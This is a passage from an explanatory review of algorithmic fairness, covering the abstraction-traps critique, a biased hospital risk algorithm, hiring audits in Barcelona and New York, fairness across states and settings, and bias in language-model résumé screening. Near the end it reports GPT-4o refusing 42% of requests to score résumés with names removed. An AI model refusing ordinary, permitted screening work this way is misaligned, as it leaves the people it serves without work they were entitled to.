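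Cavus and Yardimci recommend preferential resampling, which duplicates or removes records near the decision boundary. It reduced the gap in how far above the threshold people would land, from 0.200 to 0.0925, but the differences between methods on that measure were not statistically significant. In the income data, preferential resampling with logistic regression raised women's selection rate from 32% of men's to 112%, but it also created a new disparity by raising their true positive rate from 93% of men's to 177%.

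How a lender works out its advice also mattered. Advising rejected applicants to become like the most similar person the model would approve put a significantly greater burden on disadvantaged groups. An evolutionary search, which can propose combinations of features that no past applicant had, brought the gaps in distance and in the number of changes close to zero on all five datasets. A lender could therefore make recourse more equal by changing how it searches for advice, without retraining the model.

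## The abstraction argument, and fairness beyond the model

Benchmarks treat a model's output as the final decision. In practice, a judge may read a risk score before ruling on bail, or a recruiter may choose from a ranked list. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness depends on what these people do as well as on the model.

Selbst and colleagues criticise a field they work in, and two of them helped design the disparate impact remover, one of the paper's examples. They call most individual contributions "excellent on their own terms" but criticise the general approach.

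### The category error

Abstracting a system means describing it by its inputs, outputs and the relationship between them, ignoring how it works inside and where the inputs came from. Abstraction lets lenders and courts use the same learning algorithm. Researchers then treated fairness the same way, as a property of inputs and outputs that an algorithm could optimise.

Selbst and colleagues object to this last step. They argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that calling a model fair by itself is a category error because the model is only one component of such a system.

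Engineers often describe components in terms of what the whole system needs. For example, they call a brake reliable, although a car's safety also depends on the driver and the road. Equal error rates could likewise be a useful property of a model, even if "fair" is the wrong word for it. But most of the paper's practical advice requires only the weaker claim that a model can satisfy a fairness metric while the institution using it treats groups unequally.

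### Three frames

Selbst and colleagues describe three places to draw the boundary around a system, which they call frames. In the case of a tool for decisions about release before trial, they work as follows:

- In the algorithmic frame, the developer takes the features and labels as given and asks how accurately the model predicts, for instance, who will miss a court date. Nobody can even define fairness in this frame.
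- In the data frame, the developer also questions the features and labels and compares outputs across groups. Fairness metrics and debiasing methods belong here.
- In the sociotechnical frame, the developer includes the people and institutions around the model. The outcome that matters is whether the court releases the defendant outright, sets bail or orders detention.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) interprets fairness research as an attempt to widen the frame of ordinary machine learning to include the inequalities that optimisation produces. Selbst and colleagues agree that this wider frame, the data frame, is an improvement but think it still leaves out too much.

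### Five traps

The paper defines five traps, each a different way of neglecting social context:

- The framing trap is modelling only part of the system in which fairness is supposed to hold.
- The portability trap is reusing a tool designed for one social setting in another, where it may mislead people or harm them.
- The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure, context and political debate.
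- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people and organisations around it.
- The solutionism trap is overlooking the possibility that the best solution involves no technology.

Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers check for the abstraction traps in reverse order. The designer first asks whether a technical solution is appropriate at all, then whether the problem will stay the same once the tool is in use. Next, the designer asks whether the tool can accommodate procedure, context and disagreement, and whether it suits the setting where people will use it. Finally, the designer checks that the analysis includes the relevant data and people.

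The order matters because a designer who starts with a model and works outwards never gets the chance to decide against building it. Selbst and colleagues still accept that it may be reasonable to go ahead at any point in the checklist, as long as the designer publishes what the checks found as limitations of the work.

### When a judge comes between the score and the decision

Suppose a tool recommends release for 60% of defendants in group A and 60% in group B, which satisfies demographic parity. Judges follow every recommendation except a quarter of those to release defendants in B. The court then releases 60% of defendants in A and 45% in B. The ratio of these rates is 0.75, which would fail the four-fifths rule, even though the ratio for the tool's recommendations is 1.

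More generally, if the tool recommends release for a share r of a group, judges reject a share u of those recommendations, and judges release a share v of the people whom the tool would detain, then

release rate = r × (1 − u) + (1 − r) × v

We can turn a guarantee about r into one about releases only if we know u and v for each group. Judges can also cancel out a gap in the recommendations. If the tool recommended release for 60% of A and 48% of B, and judges followed every recommendation except a fifth of the release recommendations in A, the court would release 48% of each group.

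Selbst and colleagues cite research showing that judges do not consistently follow the recommendations of risk assessment tools. Some may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, while others may ignore it or depart from it in biased ways. A developer who tested only the tool would not see these differences.

The developer could try to compensate. If judges always rejected a quarter of the release recommendations in B, the tool could recommend release for 80% of B, and the court would then release 60%. But the extra recommendations would go to defendants with higher estimated risk, and judges who noticed might reject more of them. Asking judges to explain each rejection might work better, and it wouldn't involve the model.

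### Heterogeneous engineering

Selbst and colleagues propose addressing the framing trap with "heterogeneous engineering", the sociologist John Law's term for designing the technical and human parts of a system together. A mobile phone, for example, can't make a call without batteries, masts, network companies, regulators and agreed standards, so a phone designed without considering these would be useless.

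For a fairness tool, this means including the incentives, habits and rules of the people who use it. It doesn't mean a designer can engineer their decisions. In the bail example, the designer would specify that the metric applies to the judge's order, not the risk score. A pilot study could then measure how often judges follow the tool for each group.

Selbst and colleagues admit that nobody can plan for everything. They suggest drawing the abstraction boundary to include at least one technical element and one social element, such as an institution or a regulation, and telling users which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers.

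### A health-care algorithm with the wrong label

One of the best-documented cases of a model that looked fair within too narrow a frame comes from American hospitals. Health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, companies apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that one widely used algorithm was biased against Black patients.

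The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as a feature. Its label was each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

The algorithm was well calibrated when judged by that label. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But the programme was meant for people with complex health needs, and at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons including practical barriers to care,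 less trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

Demographic parity would have been misleading too. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as White patients to qualify. A developer who equalised selection rates would have taken places from Black patients, although they were sicker at every level of predicted risk. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model would have to predict.

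Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label. The figures below describe the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

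The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that researchers who assume a trade-off between fairness and accuracy fall into the framing trap, because they hide the possibility that the accurate decision is also the fair one. In this case, the model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so it looks less accurate than the cost model only if cost is the right target. It also selected nearly twice as large a share of Black patients as the cost model.

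The hospital case supports the critique in one respect. To discover the bias, someone had to know what the programme was for and suspect that spending might not reflect illness equally well in both groups. Nobody could have discovered it from a table of scores, costs and races.

The repair was much narrower. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that it required no new statistical technique, only different labels. Choosing labels is part of the data frame. An ordinary calibration test exposed the bias when it used health instead of cost as the outcome. The new label didn't remove the barriers to care that had made cost misleading.

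Part of the search for a better label can be automated. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the same problem and reports that data on 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of the three candidate labels. A person still had to think of recording chronic conditions as an alternative to cost.

In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that the study was not meant to discourage the use of AI in health care, and that developers should run basic audits before a product reaches patients. But this algorithm would have passed an audit that used cost as the label.

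### Seven stages of hiring in Barcelona

Hiring usually involves a series of decisions, and small disparities can accumulate. If a group passes each of three stages at 90% of another group's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the group's overall rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the other group's, which violates the rule.

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited such a process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022, and divides the process into seven stages:

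1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and makes the final choice.

Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists for particular kinds of job were less equal:

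| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates the search matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In 15 of 20 sectors, the search matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries on average. The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Older people may have been excluded, or someone may have removed their records from the dataset.

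Galdón-Clavell found the gaps in shortlisting by calculating an ordinary ratio of selection rates and splitting it by salary and working hours. An auditor can do this with a table of data, and it didn't require a sociotechnical frame.

Examining the whole process showed how little the agency knew about it. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records whether they do. The agency also keeps no record of which keywords they choose or why they reject people, and the vendor does not disclose how its software ranks candidates. An auditor who looked only at the software would not have known that the analysts' choices went unrecorded.

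These gaps in the records also limit the audit, which maps seven stages but can't measure what happens at each one. It therefore can't determine how much of a disparity comes from the candidates, the software or the analysts. The data lack information about skills or experience, which may explain some of the differences. The figures on missing data are hard to reconcile. According to the paper, 24% of records lack a gender, yet there are more than 240,000 entries each for women and men, which together would be nearly the whole dataset.

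The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates fell by about half over the same period, so the narrowing may partly reflect tougher competition for everyone. Galdón-Clavell concludes that one-off audits are not enough and recommends continuous monitoring. The inference is reasonable, although Galdón-Clavell founded an auditing firm, Eticas.ai, that could benefit from this recommendation.

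### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, is an example of a law that draws the abstraction boundary around the tool. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

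The law applies to software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human discretion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that the audit must include a disparate impact analysis of the tool. Auditors compare outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity. They don't have to examine how recruiters write the job description, which candidates they pick from the tool's list, or whom the employer hires.

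Even as a test of the tool, the audit can miss large differences between groups. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If those 50 all score 90 in group A and 60 in group B, an employer who interviews the top 50 applicants will interview nobody from group B. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Local Law 144* that neither the median comparison nor the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft of the rules can reliably detect bias.

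Averaging over many jobs can also hide disparities, just as separate checks for race and sex can miss a gap that affects women of one race. A tool that favours group B for warehouse jobs and group A for finance jobs can still advance the same share of each group overall.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani and Bana, 2026) found disparities of this kind in 4 million real applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Under US employment standards, 26% of applications from Black people went to positions where the results had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 15% of applications from Asian people went to positions where they had an adverse impact on Asian applicants. eWeek's *Stanford Study* identifies the vendor as Pymetrics and reports that about one in ten positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions must have attracted more applications from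 Black people than most, so chance is a less likely explanation for the disparities.

Bana explained in an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that earlier research had averaged results over all the positions a vendor screened for. US law, however, evaluates adverse impact one position at a time. Dunham also reports that about 40,000 more applications would have moved forward if the tool had advanced every group at the rate of the most favoured one.

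Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms also recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected by chance. Some of them might have been weak candidates whom ten unrelated screening tools would also have rejected. But no audit of a single employer could detect the pattern, because it arises when many employers rely on the same vendor.

Compliance with the law has also been poor. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers in which only 5% had published an audit. Of the published audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence about hiring tools in general because employers with worse results had a reason not to publish. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

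### Replies to the critique

Every analysis leaves something out, so a critic can always complain that the boundary is too narrow. Selbst and colleagues accept this. They call abstraction essential to computer science and say that including everyone and everything connected with a model would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They object that researchers often end up with a boundary by accident, because of what data they can get, and don't tell users what lies outside it. A researcher who says that a guarantee covers only a tool's recommendations has answered part of this criticism.

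*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) accepts many of the criticisms of fairness research but argues that formal methods can still help people who want deeper social change. These methods can measure a problem, as when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that several commercial face-analysis systems worked significantly worse for women and people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM later reported that they had improved their systems, and some governments restricted the technology after further research and campaigning. Formal proofs can also show the limits of a policy, as the impossibility results do for risk scores.

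Formal methods also force institutions to state their goals. Suppose a city can subsidise one of two households. The subsidy would reduce the first household's chance of eviction from 90% to 80%, or the second's from 40% to 5%. A city that wants the fewest evictions should help the second household, while a city that wants to reduce the highest risk should help the first. An official told to "help families in need" could choose either without explaining why. Once the city writes down its objective, residents can see and debate it.

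Abebe and colleagues also describe the dangers, which count against the more optimistic versions of this defence. A measure loses its value when people begin to optimise for it. The four-fifths rule began as a way to detect possible discrimination, but some practitioners now treat it as the goal and neglect other kinds of bias. Measuring a problem also doesn't create the will to solve it, as the well-documented scale of homelessness shows. Proof that a system works badly may only lead people to make it more accurate, when they should be asking whether anyone should use it.

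Another reply is that the people around a model are harder to audit than the model. Abebe and colleagues note that a vague standard, such as hiring the "most qualified applicant", can leave important choices to people whose decisions are less open to scrutiny. Evidence from hiring supports this. Bommasani and Bana could rerun the vendor's algorithms to see how every applicant would have fared at every position, because the algorithms always give the same answer to the same input. Nobody can rerun a recruiter's decisions this way, and the analysts in Barcelona left no record of their reasons.

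Selbst and colleagues say that decisions by judges and probation officers have great potential for bias, and they advise researchers to compare any proposed tool with the existing human process. In response to the auditing problem, they say that people usually remain involved after an organisation adopts a tool. If analysts still write the shortlists, a thorough audit of the software can't establish that the shortlists are fair. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends that organisations record search terms and other human interventions.

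The critique is weakest on how far to widen the frame. Including at least one social element is a start, but a designer still needs a way to choose which one. In the hospital case, the obvious candidate was the doctor, who saw the scores and helped decide whom to enrol. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. If the hospital had kept the number of patients enrolled at each risk level but picked them at random, the share would have been 18.3%. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised it to 26.9%. A designer who added only the doctors to the analysis would have learned that doctors corrected little of the bias, but not that the bias came from using cost as the label.

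Selbst and colleagues have a partial answer, since their advice on framing includes checking that the outcome in the data matches the one the tool is meant to predict. In the hospital's case, that check would have raised the question of whether cost matched need. But a designer has to know a good deal about health care to see that the relationship between the two differs by race.

Other researchers have tried to choose the boundary more systematically. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people with different perspectives build causal theories of the problem together before anyone designs a product. The group could include a patient or nurse who knows why some sick people cost little, although participants still have to decide when their theory is complete. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) sets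 a stricter standard, counting a solution as successful only if the entire system produces fewer biases. Barcelona Activa could not currently apply that test, because it does not systematically collect data on what employers do with its shortlists.

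## Moving a metric or method to a new setting

A designer who includes judges or recruiters in the analysis of a tool ends up with a tool built for one court or one employer. Selbst and colleagues accept this consequence, and they use the term "portability trap" for the opposite habit of reusing a tool in a setting it was not designed for.

### How fairness became a module

Programmers learn early to write code that works anywhere, and they tend to see such code as more useful, skilful and elegant. Machine learning reinforces this habit by grouping problems by the kind of prediction they require. Predicting who will default on a loan, who will reoffend and who will do badly in a job all count as binary classification, which means sorting people into two classes, so a better algorithm for one looks like a better algorithm for all three.

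Fairness researchers kept this approach by making fairness a module that a developer can plug in without knowing much about the setting. Some write a definition of fairness as a term that developers can add to any training objective. Others edit the training data, as the disparate impact remover does, so that any algorithm can use the result. Selbst and colleagues also mention a "fair wrapper" that fits around any finished classifier.

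These modules carry assumptions, such as "we're all equal", and the code runs whether or not they hold in the new setting.

Machine learning has tools for moving between settings, such as domain adaptation, which adjusts a model when the people it will be used on differ from those in the training data. Suppose the lender in the example equalises approval rates at 30% by approving three-quarters of A's high band, all of B's high band and a quarter of B's middle band. It then opens a branch in a city where B's applicants have the same mix of scores as A's. Under the same rule, the lender now approves 30% of A and 50% of B. Under its original rule, with no fairness method, it would have approved 40% of each. If the lender knows the new mix of scores, it can recalculate its rule and remove the gap.

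Selbst and colleagues object that domain adaptation represents a change of setting only as a change in how often each combination of features and label occurs. If a résumé screen and a bail tool produced data with identical statistics, domain adaptation would find nothing to adjust. But a false positive means an unnecessary interview in hiring and an unnecessary detention in court, so the same gap in false positive rates matters far more in court. They add that even two courts may have such different local concerns that a system doesn't transfer well between them.

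### Generators and scripts

The main illustration in the abstraction traps critique comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French generators and light bulbs that failed when a development project took them to West Africa. The engineers had designed for a different standard of electrical socket and had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people would meter and pay for the electricity.

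Akrich uses "script" to mean a designer's built-in expectations about how people will use a technology. A script works only if everything it relies on is in place. The designer of a bail tool might expect judges to read a risk category and follow the recommendation, while the designer of a hiring tool might expect recruiters to interview everyone above the cut-off. If judges in a new court ignore the categories, the same software will have different effects.

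Selbst and colleagues conclude from this that the intended outcomes "will always be disrupted" when a tool moves to a new setting, and that designing for portability "will almost always undo" the possibility of fairness. Akrich's example supports a weaker claim, because the generators failed for particular reasons that engineers who knew the villages could have addressed.

### From one US state to another

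The smallest change of setting keeps the prediction task and changes only the population. For years researchers had little data for studying this, because so many relied on Adult, the 1994 census dataset used in several of the experiments described earlier. Hundreds of papers had used Adult to develop or compare fairness methods, according to *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021).

The task in the Adult dataset is to predict who earned more than $50,000, which was a high income in 1994. Only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women in the data earned that much, so a model could look accurate for women by labelling all of them low-income. Changing this arbitrary cut-off would also change the gaps between groups, and can change the conclusions about a method.

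Ding and colleagues replaced the Adult dataset with Folktables, a collection of datasets from newer census surveys that Cruz and Hardt later used in their comparison. It covers every state and several years, and its tasks include predicting income, employment and health insurance. When they used a model trained on one state's data in another state, fairness changed unpredictably. Fairness was much more stable when they reused a model in later years.

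Debiasing a model before moving it to a new setting doesn't solve the problem. In *Context matters for fairness*, Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) trained income models separately on each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico, using both reweighing and the penalty designed by Kamishima and colleagues. They then tested each model in all the other places. Debiasing reduced the gaps in error rates between racial groups, but the single-state models typically still had larger gaps than a model trained on the whole country.

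The debiased national model had large gaps between Black and White people in some states, including Montana and Missouri. Montana's gap means little because the data include only 20 Black people there. The data include about 2,200 in Missouri, so a small sample is a much less likely explanation for the gap there.

Ghodsi and colleagues also tested whether models move more successfully between states with similar data. They measured the distance between states' average features and found that the national model generally had smaller gaps in states that resembled the country as a whole. But similarity was an unreliable guide. North Carolina was the most similar to the other states and Massachusetts the least, yet their gaps in error rates, summed over both kinds of error, were 0.35 and 0.30 respectively. Equal error rates could also mislead. The model trained in Puerto Rico, where only 12%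 of people earned more than $50,000, had similar false negative rates across groups because it missed nearly all the high earners.

If a developer assumes a limit on how much the population will change, they can guarantee in advance that a fairness metric will worsen by no more than a certain amount. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives such upper bounds and compares them with real moves between states. Some of the bounds assume that only the mix of features changes, and that people with the same features still have the same chance of a positive label. That assumption holds in the example of the lender's new branch, but a real lender couldn't confirm it without repayment records from the new branch.

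Another approach is to prepare for the new setting during training. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) tests a method called STABLE, which was trained on data from 80,000 Californians and tuned on data from three other states. Across 11 further states, STABLE stayed closer to its target for equalized odds than the alternatives did, with similar or better accuracy. Ordinary post-processing missed the target in all 11 states.

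These experiments support the warning about portability even though the survey, the question and the country stayed the same. STABLE's results also suggest that some methods transfer better than others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that moving a tool always disrupts it.

### One threshold method in eight evaluations

Moving a method to another field changes more than the population. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied ThresholdOptimizer, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, to data on reoffending, income, bar exams, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and school grades. The tool sets a separate threshold for each group. The eight evaluations covered seven datasets, because two used the same law school records.

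Combining each evaluation with two or three types of model gave 21 cases. Narla measured the gap in selection rates between the most and least often selected groups, then set the tool to demographic parity. The gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, and widened in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5 points.

The five failures among the high-disparity cases turned out to be problems of measurement. Two separate checks reversed them:

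| Case | Gap before and after, as first measured | Check | Gap before and after, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 55 → 71 points | Ignore groups under 30 people | 39 → 19 points |
| Reoffending, random forest | 57 → 71 points | Ignore groups under 30 people | 20 → 16 points |
| Income, logistic regression | 30 → 35 points | Ignore groups under 30 people | 30 → 11 points |
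| Income, gradient-boosted trees | 30 → 37 points | Ignore groups under 30 people | 30 → 8 points |
| School grades, random forest | 24 → 36 points | Choose thresholds on fresh data | 24 → 1 point |

The COMPAS reoffending test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. The gap between groups of that size can only be a multiple of one-seventh, and the 71-point gap was five-sevenths. A different decision about one person could have changed it substantially. The random forest, by contrast, failed because it had memorised its training records, so the thresholds Narla chose on those records did not suit new students.

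With small groups excluded, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 high-disparity cases. Five of those cases come from the duplicated law school data, but counting duplicates once still gives 10 of 11 or 11 of 12. On the law school data, the tool removed more than 90% of the gap with every model. When Narla measured accuracy on those data, two of the three models had lost about 15 percentage points and the third had lost one.

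The count makes the results for near-fair cases look more solid than they are. All four come from two loan datasets, and one of the three "worsened" cases only went from 1.8 to 1.9 points. On farm loans, the gap between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points with gradient-boosted trees, but the model had also begun predicting defaults for about 16% to 19% of each type instead of 2%. Relative to those rates, the gap shrank. Partnerships went from being flagged 0.65 times as often as corporations to 1.04 times as often.

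The jump in predicted defaults probably came largely from a setting unrelated to fairness. Narla had set the tool to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on defaulters and accuracy on repayers. Because 5% of borrowers in the farm data default, missing one defaulter counted as much as wrongly flagging 19 repayers. The original models had used an ordinary threshold of one half, so the comparison can't separate the effect of this objective from that of the fairness constraint.

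Consumer loans had the same problem on a larger scale. Before debiasing, the model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely to default 2.8 times as often as the richest. Afterwards, the two rates were nearly equal because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4% overall, although only 20% defaulted. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would turn away many reliable borrowers, including poor ones.

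When measured properly, the tool reduced gaps in most fields, which counts against the strong version of the portability trap. Whether anyone would benefit depended on the objective, and choosing one sensibly requires knowing how lenders use the predictions.

### A college's early-warning system

Even the meaning of a favourable prediction can change when a metric moves from lending to a college. In lending, a positive prediction brings a loan. A college's early-warning system predicts which new students will complete their programme, so that advisers can contact those at risk, and a positive prediction takes a student off the list for help.

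McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of adjusting such predictions, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the vendor's system, so they trained a replica and treated it as a closed system. Its individual predictions may differ from the real system's. The replica predicted that 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students would succeed. Its error rates imply that about 84% and 66% actually did, so most of the gap in predictions reflected a difference in completion.

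Two of the methods require the user to specify which group is disadvantaged, and the researchers' implementations assumed it was the smallest. For residency, the smallest group was international students, who were already ahead. Reject-option classification widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 21. The other method, bias mitigation, estimates how a prediction would change if the student belonged to a different group. It changed 706 predictions, all in favour of international students. Among international students who would not complete their programme, the share wrongly expected to succeed rose from 56% to 77%, so advisers would miss more of the students who were struggling.

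To fix this, McConvey and colleagues treated the group with the lowest predicted success rate as disadvantaged. Reject-option classification then narrowed the gap from 16.1 points to 8.6, but the system also missed more of the struggling domestic students, 50% instead of 44%. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because their version could act only on a minority. They stress that a low predicted success rate is another rough proxy, and that the college would need to define disadvantage with its students and staff.

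The number of advisers also limits how many students a college can flag. The replica's original thresholds flagged roughly 8% to 25% of students, depending on the group, which is about what a college can handle. One method moved every group's predicted success rate close to 50%, so it flagged about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term. However, the researchers had chosen the 50% target themselves, and a target of 85% would have flagged about 15% of each group.

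Another method nearly equalised true positive rates between men and women by predicting success for almost everyone. As a result, the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. McConvey and colleagues call results like this "fairness theatre", where the figures on a dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

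They had planned to test a seventh method, but its published version handles only two groups, and they estimated that a single comparison of domestic and international students would take months of computing.

The study is good evidence for the portability trap, although reject-option classification doesn't require treating the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. The error arose because the method doesn't specify how to identify the disadvantaged group, so the code used group size as a default. This happened to work for age and gender, where the smallest group also had the lowest predicted success rate, but it failed for residency.

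### Anti-bias instructions for language models

A language model can read résumés for almost any job, and the most portable way to make it fairer is to add an instruction to the prompt. Earlier studies found that telling a model to ignore race and gender nearly eliminated bias in simple hiring tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions still worked when the prompt was more like a real employer's.

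In one study, researchers gave models résumés that differed only in the candidate's name, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. With only these inputs, the open models tested had gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates between Black and White candidates. The researchers then added the name, location and culture statement of a real company, such as Meta or General Motors, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, gaps reached up to 12 points, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

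The effects were hard to predict. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but adding a top-10% requirement to the prompt brought it back. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's statement made little difference. Race and gender never appeared in the models' written reasons, even for résumés where changing the name changed the decision.

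Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, the numbers a model uses internally to represent text. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios, and average its activations separately for people of different races or genders.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, and scale the result, to find the direction in which the groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction.
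4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations to the midpoint along that direction, at every layer and every piece of text.

If u is the direction, scaled to length one, and b is the midpoint, the edit replaces each activation v with

v − (v · u − b) × u

Suppose the two groups average 3 and 1 along the direction. The edit sets every candidate's value to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

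This kept the gap below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Removing names would not have hidden that clue. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

The failed instructions are a clear case of the portability trap, because the task and the models had stayed the same. The instructions had passed their tests, but they stopped working when a few paragraphs about an employer were added. The edit kept working under the same changes, even though Karvonen and Marks had derived it from invented scenarios rather than résumés, so fairness can sometimes survive a move to a new setting.

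The edit can't be moved to every setting. It requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model can't use it. It also builds in the idea that race and gender should not affect the decision, and that idea of fairness doesn't suit every medical decision. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on screening decisions, without detailed job descriptions, and with only two races and two genders.

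*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding about instructions. Five models scored 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than otherwise identical candidates with male names. Telling the models to ignore gender reduced the difference only to 0.14, which was not a significant change, though the study tested only one wording. Removing names made the male and female versions identical, so the difference nearly disappeared, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests without names.

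A bias correction may also stop working when a vendor updates its model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of matched candidates each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. An employer that had added a fixed bonus for Black candidates to offset the 2023 model's bias would have made the gap worse with many later models.

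*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, but the internal model signals that influenced hiring did differ between them. These differences might affect decisions when the prompt or task changes, though the experiment did not establish that they would.

Bias can also differ between kinds of decision. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less. An employer that tested only the hiring decision would miss the bias against women in pay.

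## What a metric leaves out: the kinds of discrimination and the law

A fairness metric measures the gap between groups but not its cause. Two employers can have the same gap for different reasons, and the reason determines who has done wrong and how to correct it. In describing the formalism trap, Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable, and that a mathematical definition leaves out all three properties.

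### Procedure, context and disagreement

Fairness is procedural because it depends on how someone reached a decision as well as on the result. An American employer breaks the law by firing a worker because of her race but not by firing her for repeated lateness, although a table of outcomes would look identical in both cases.

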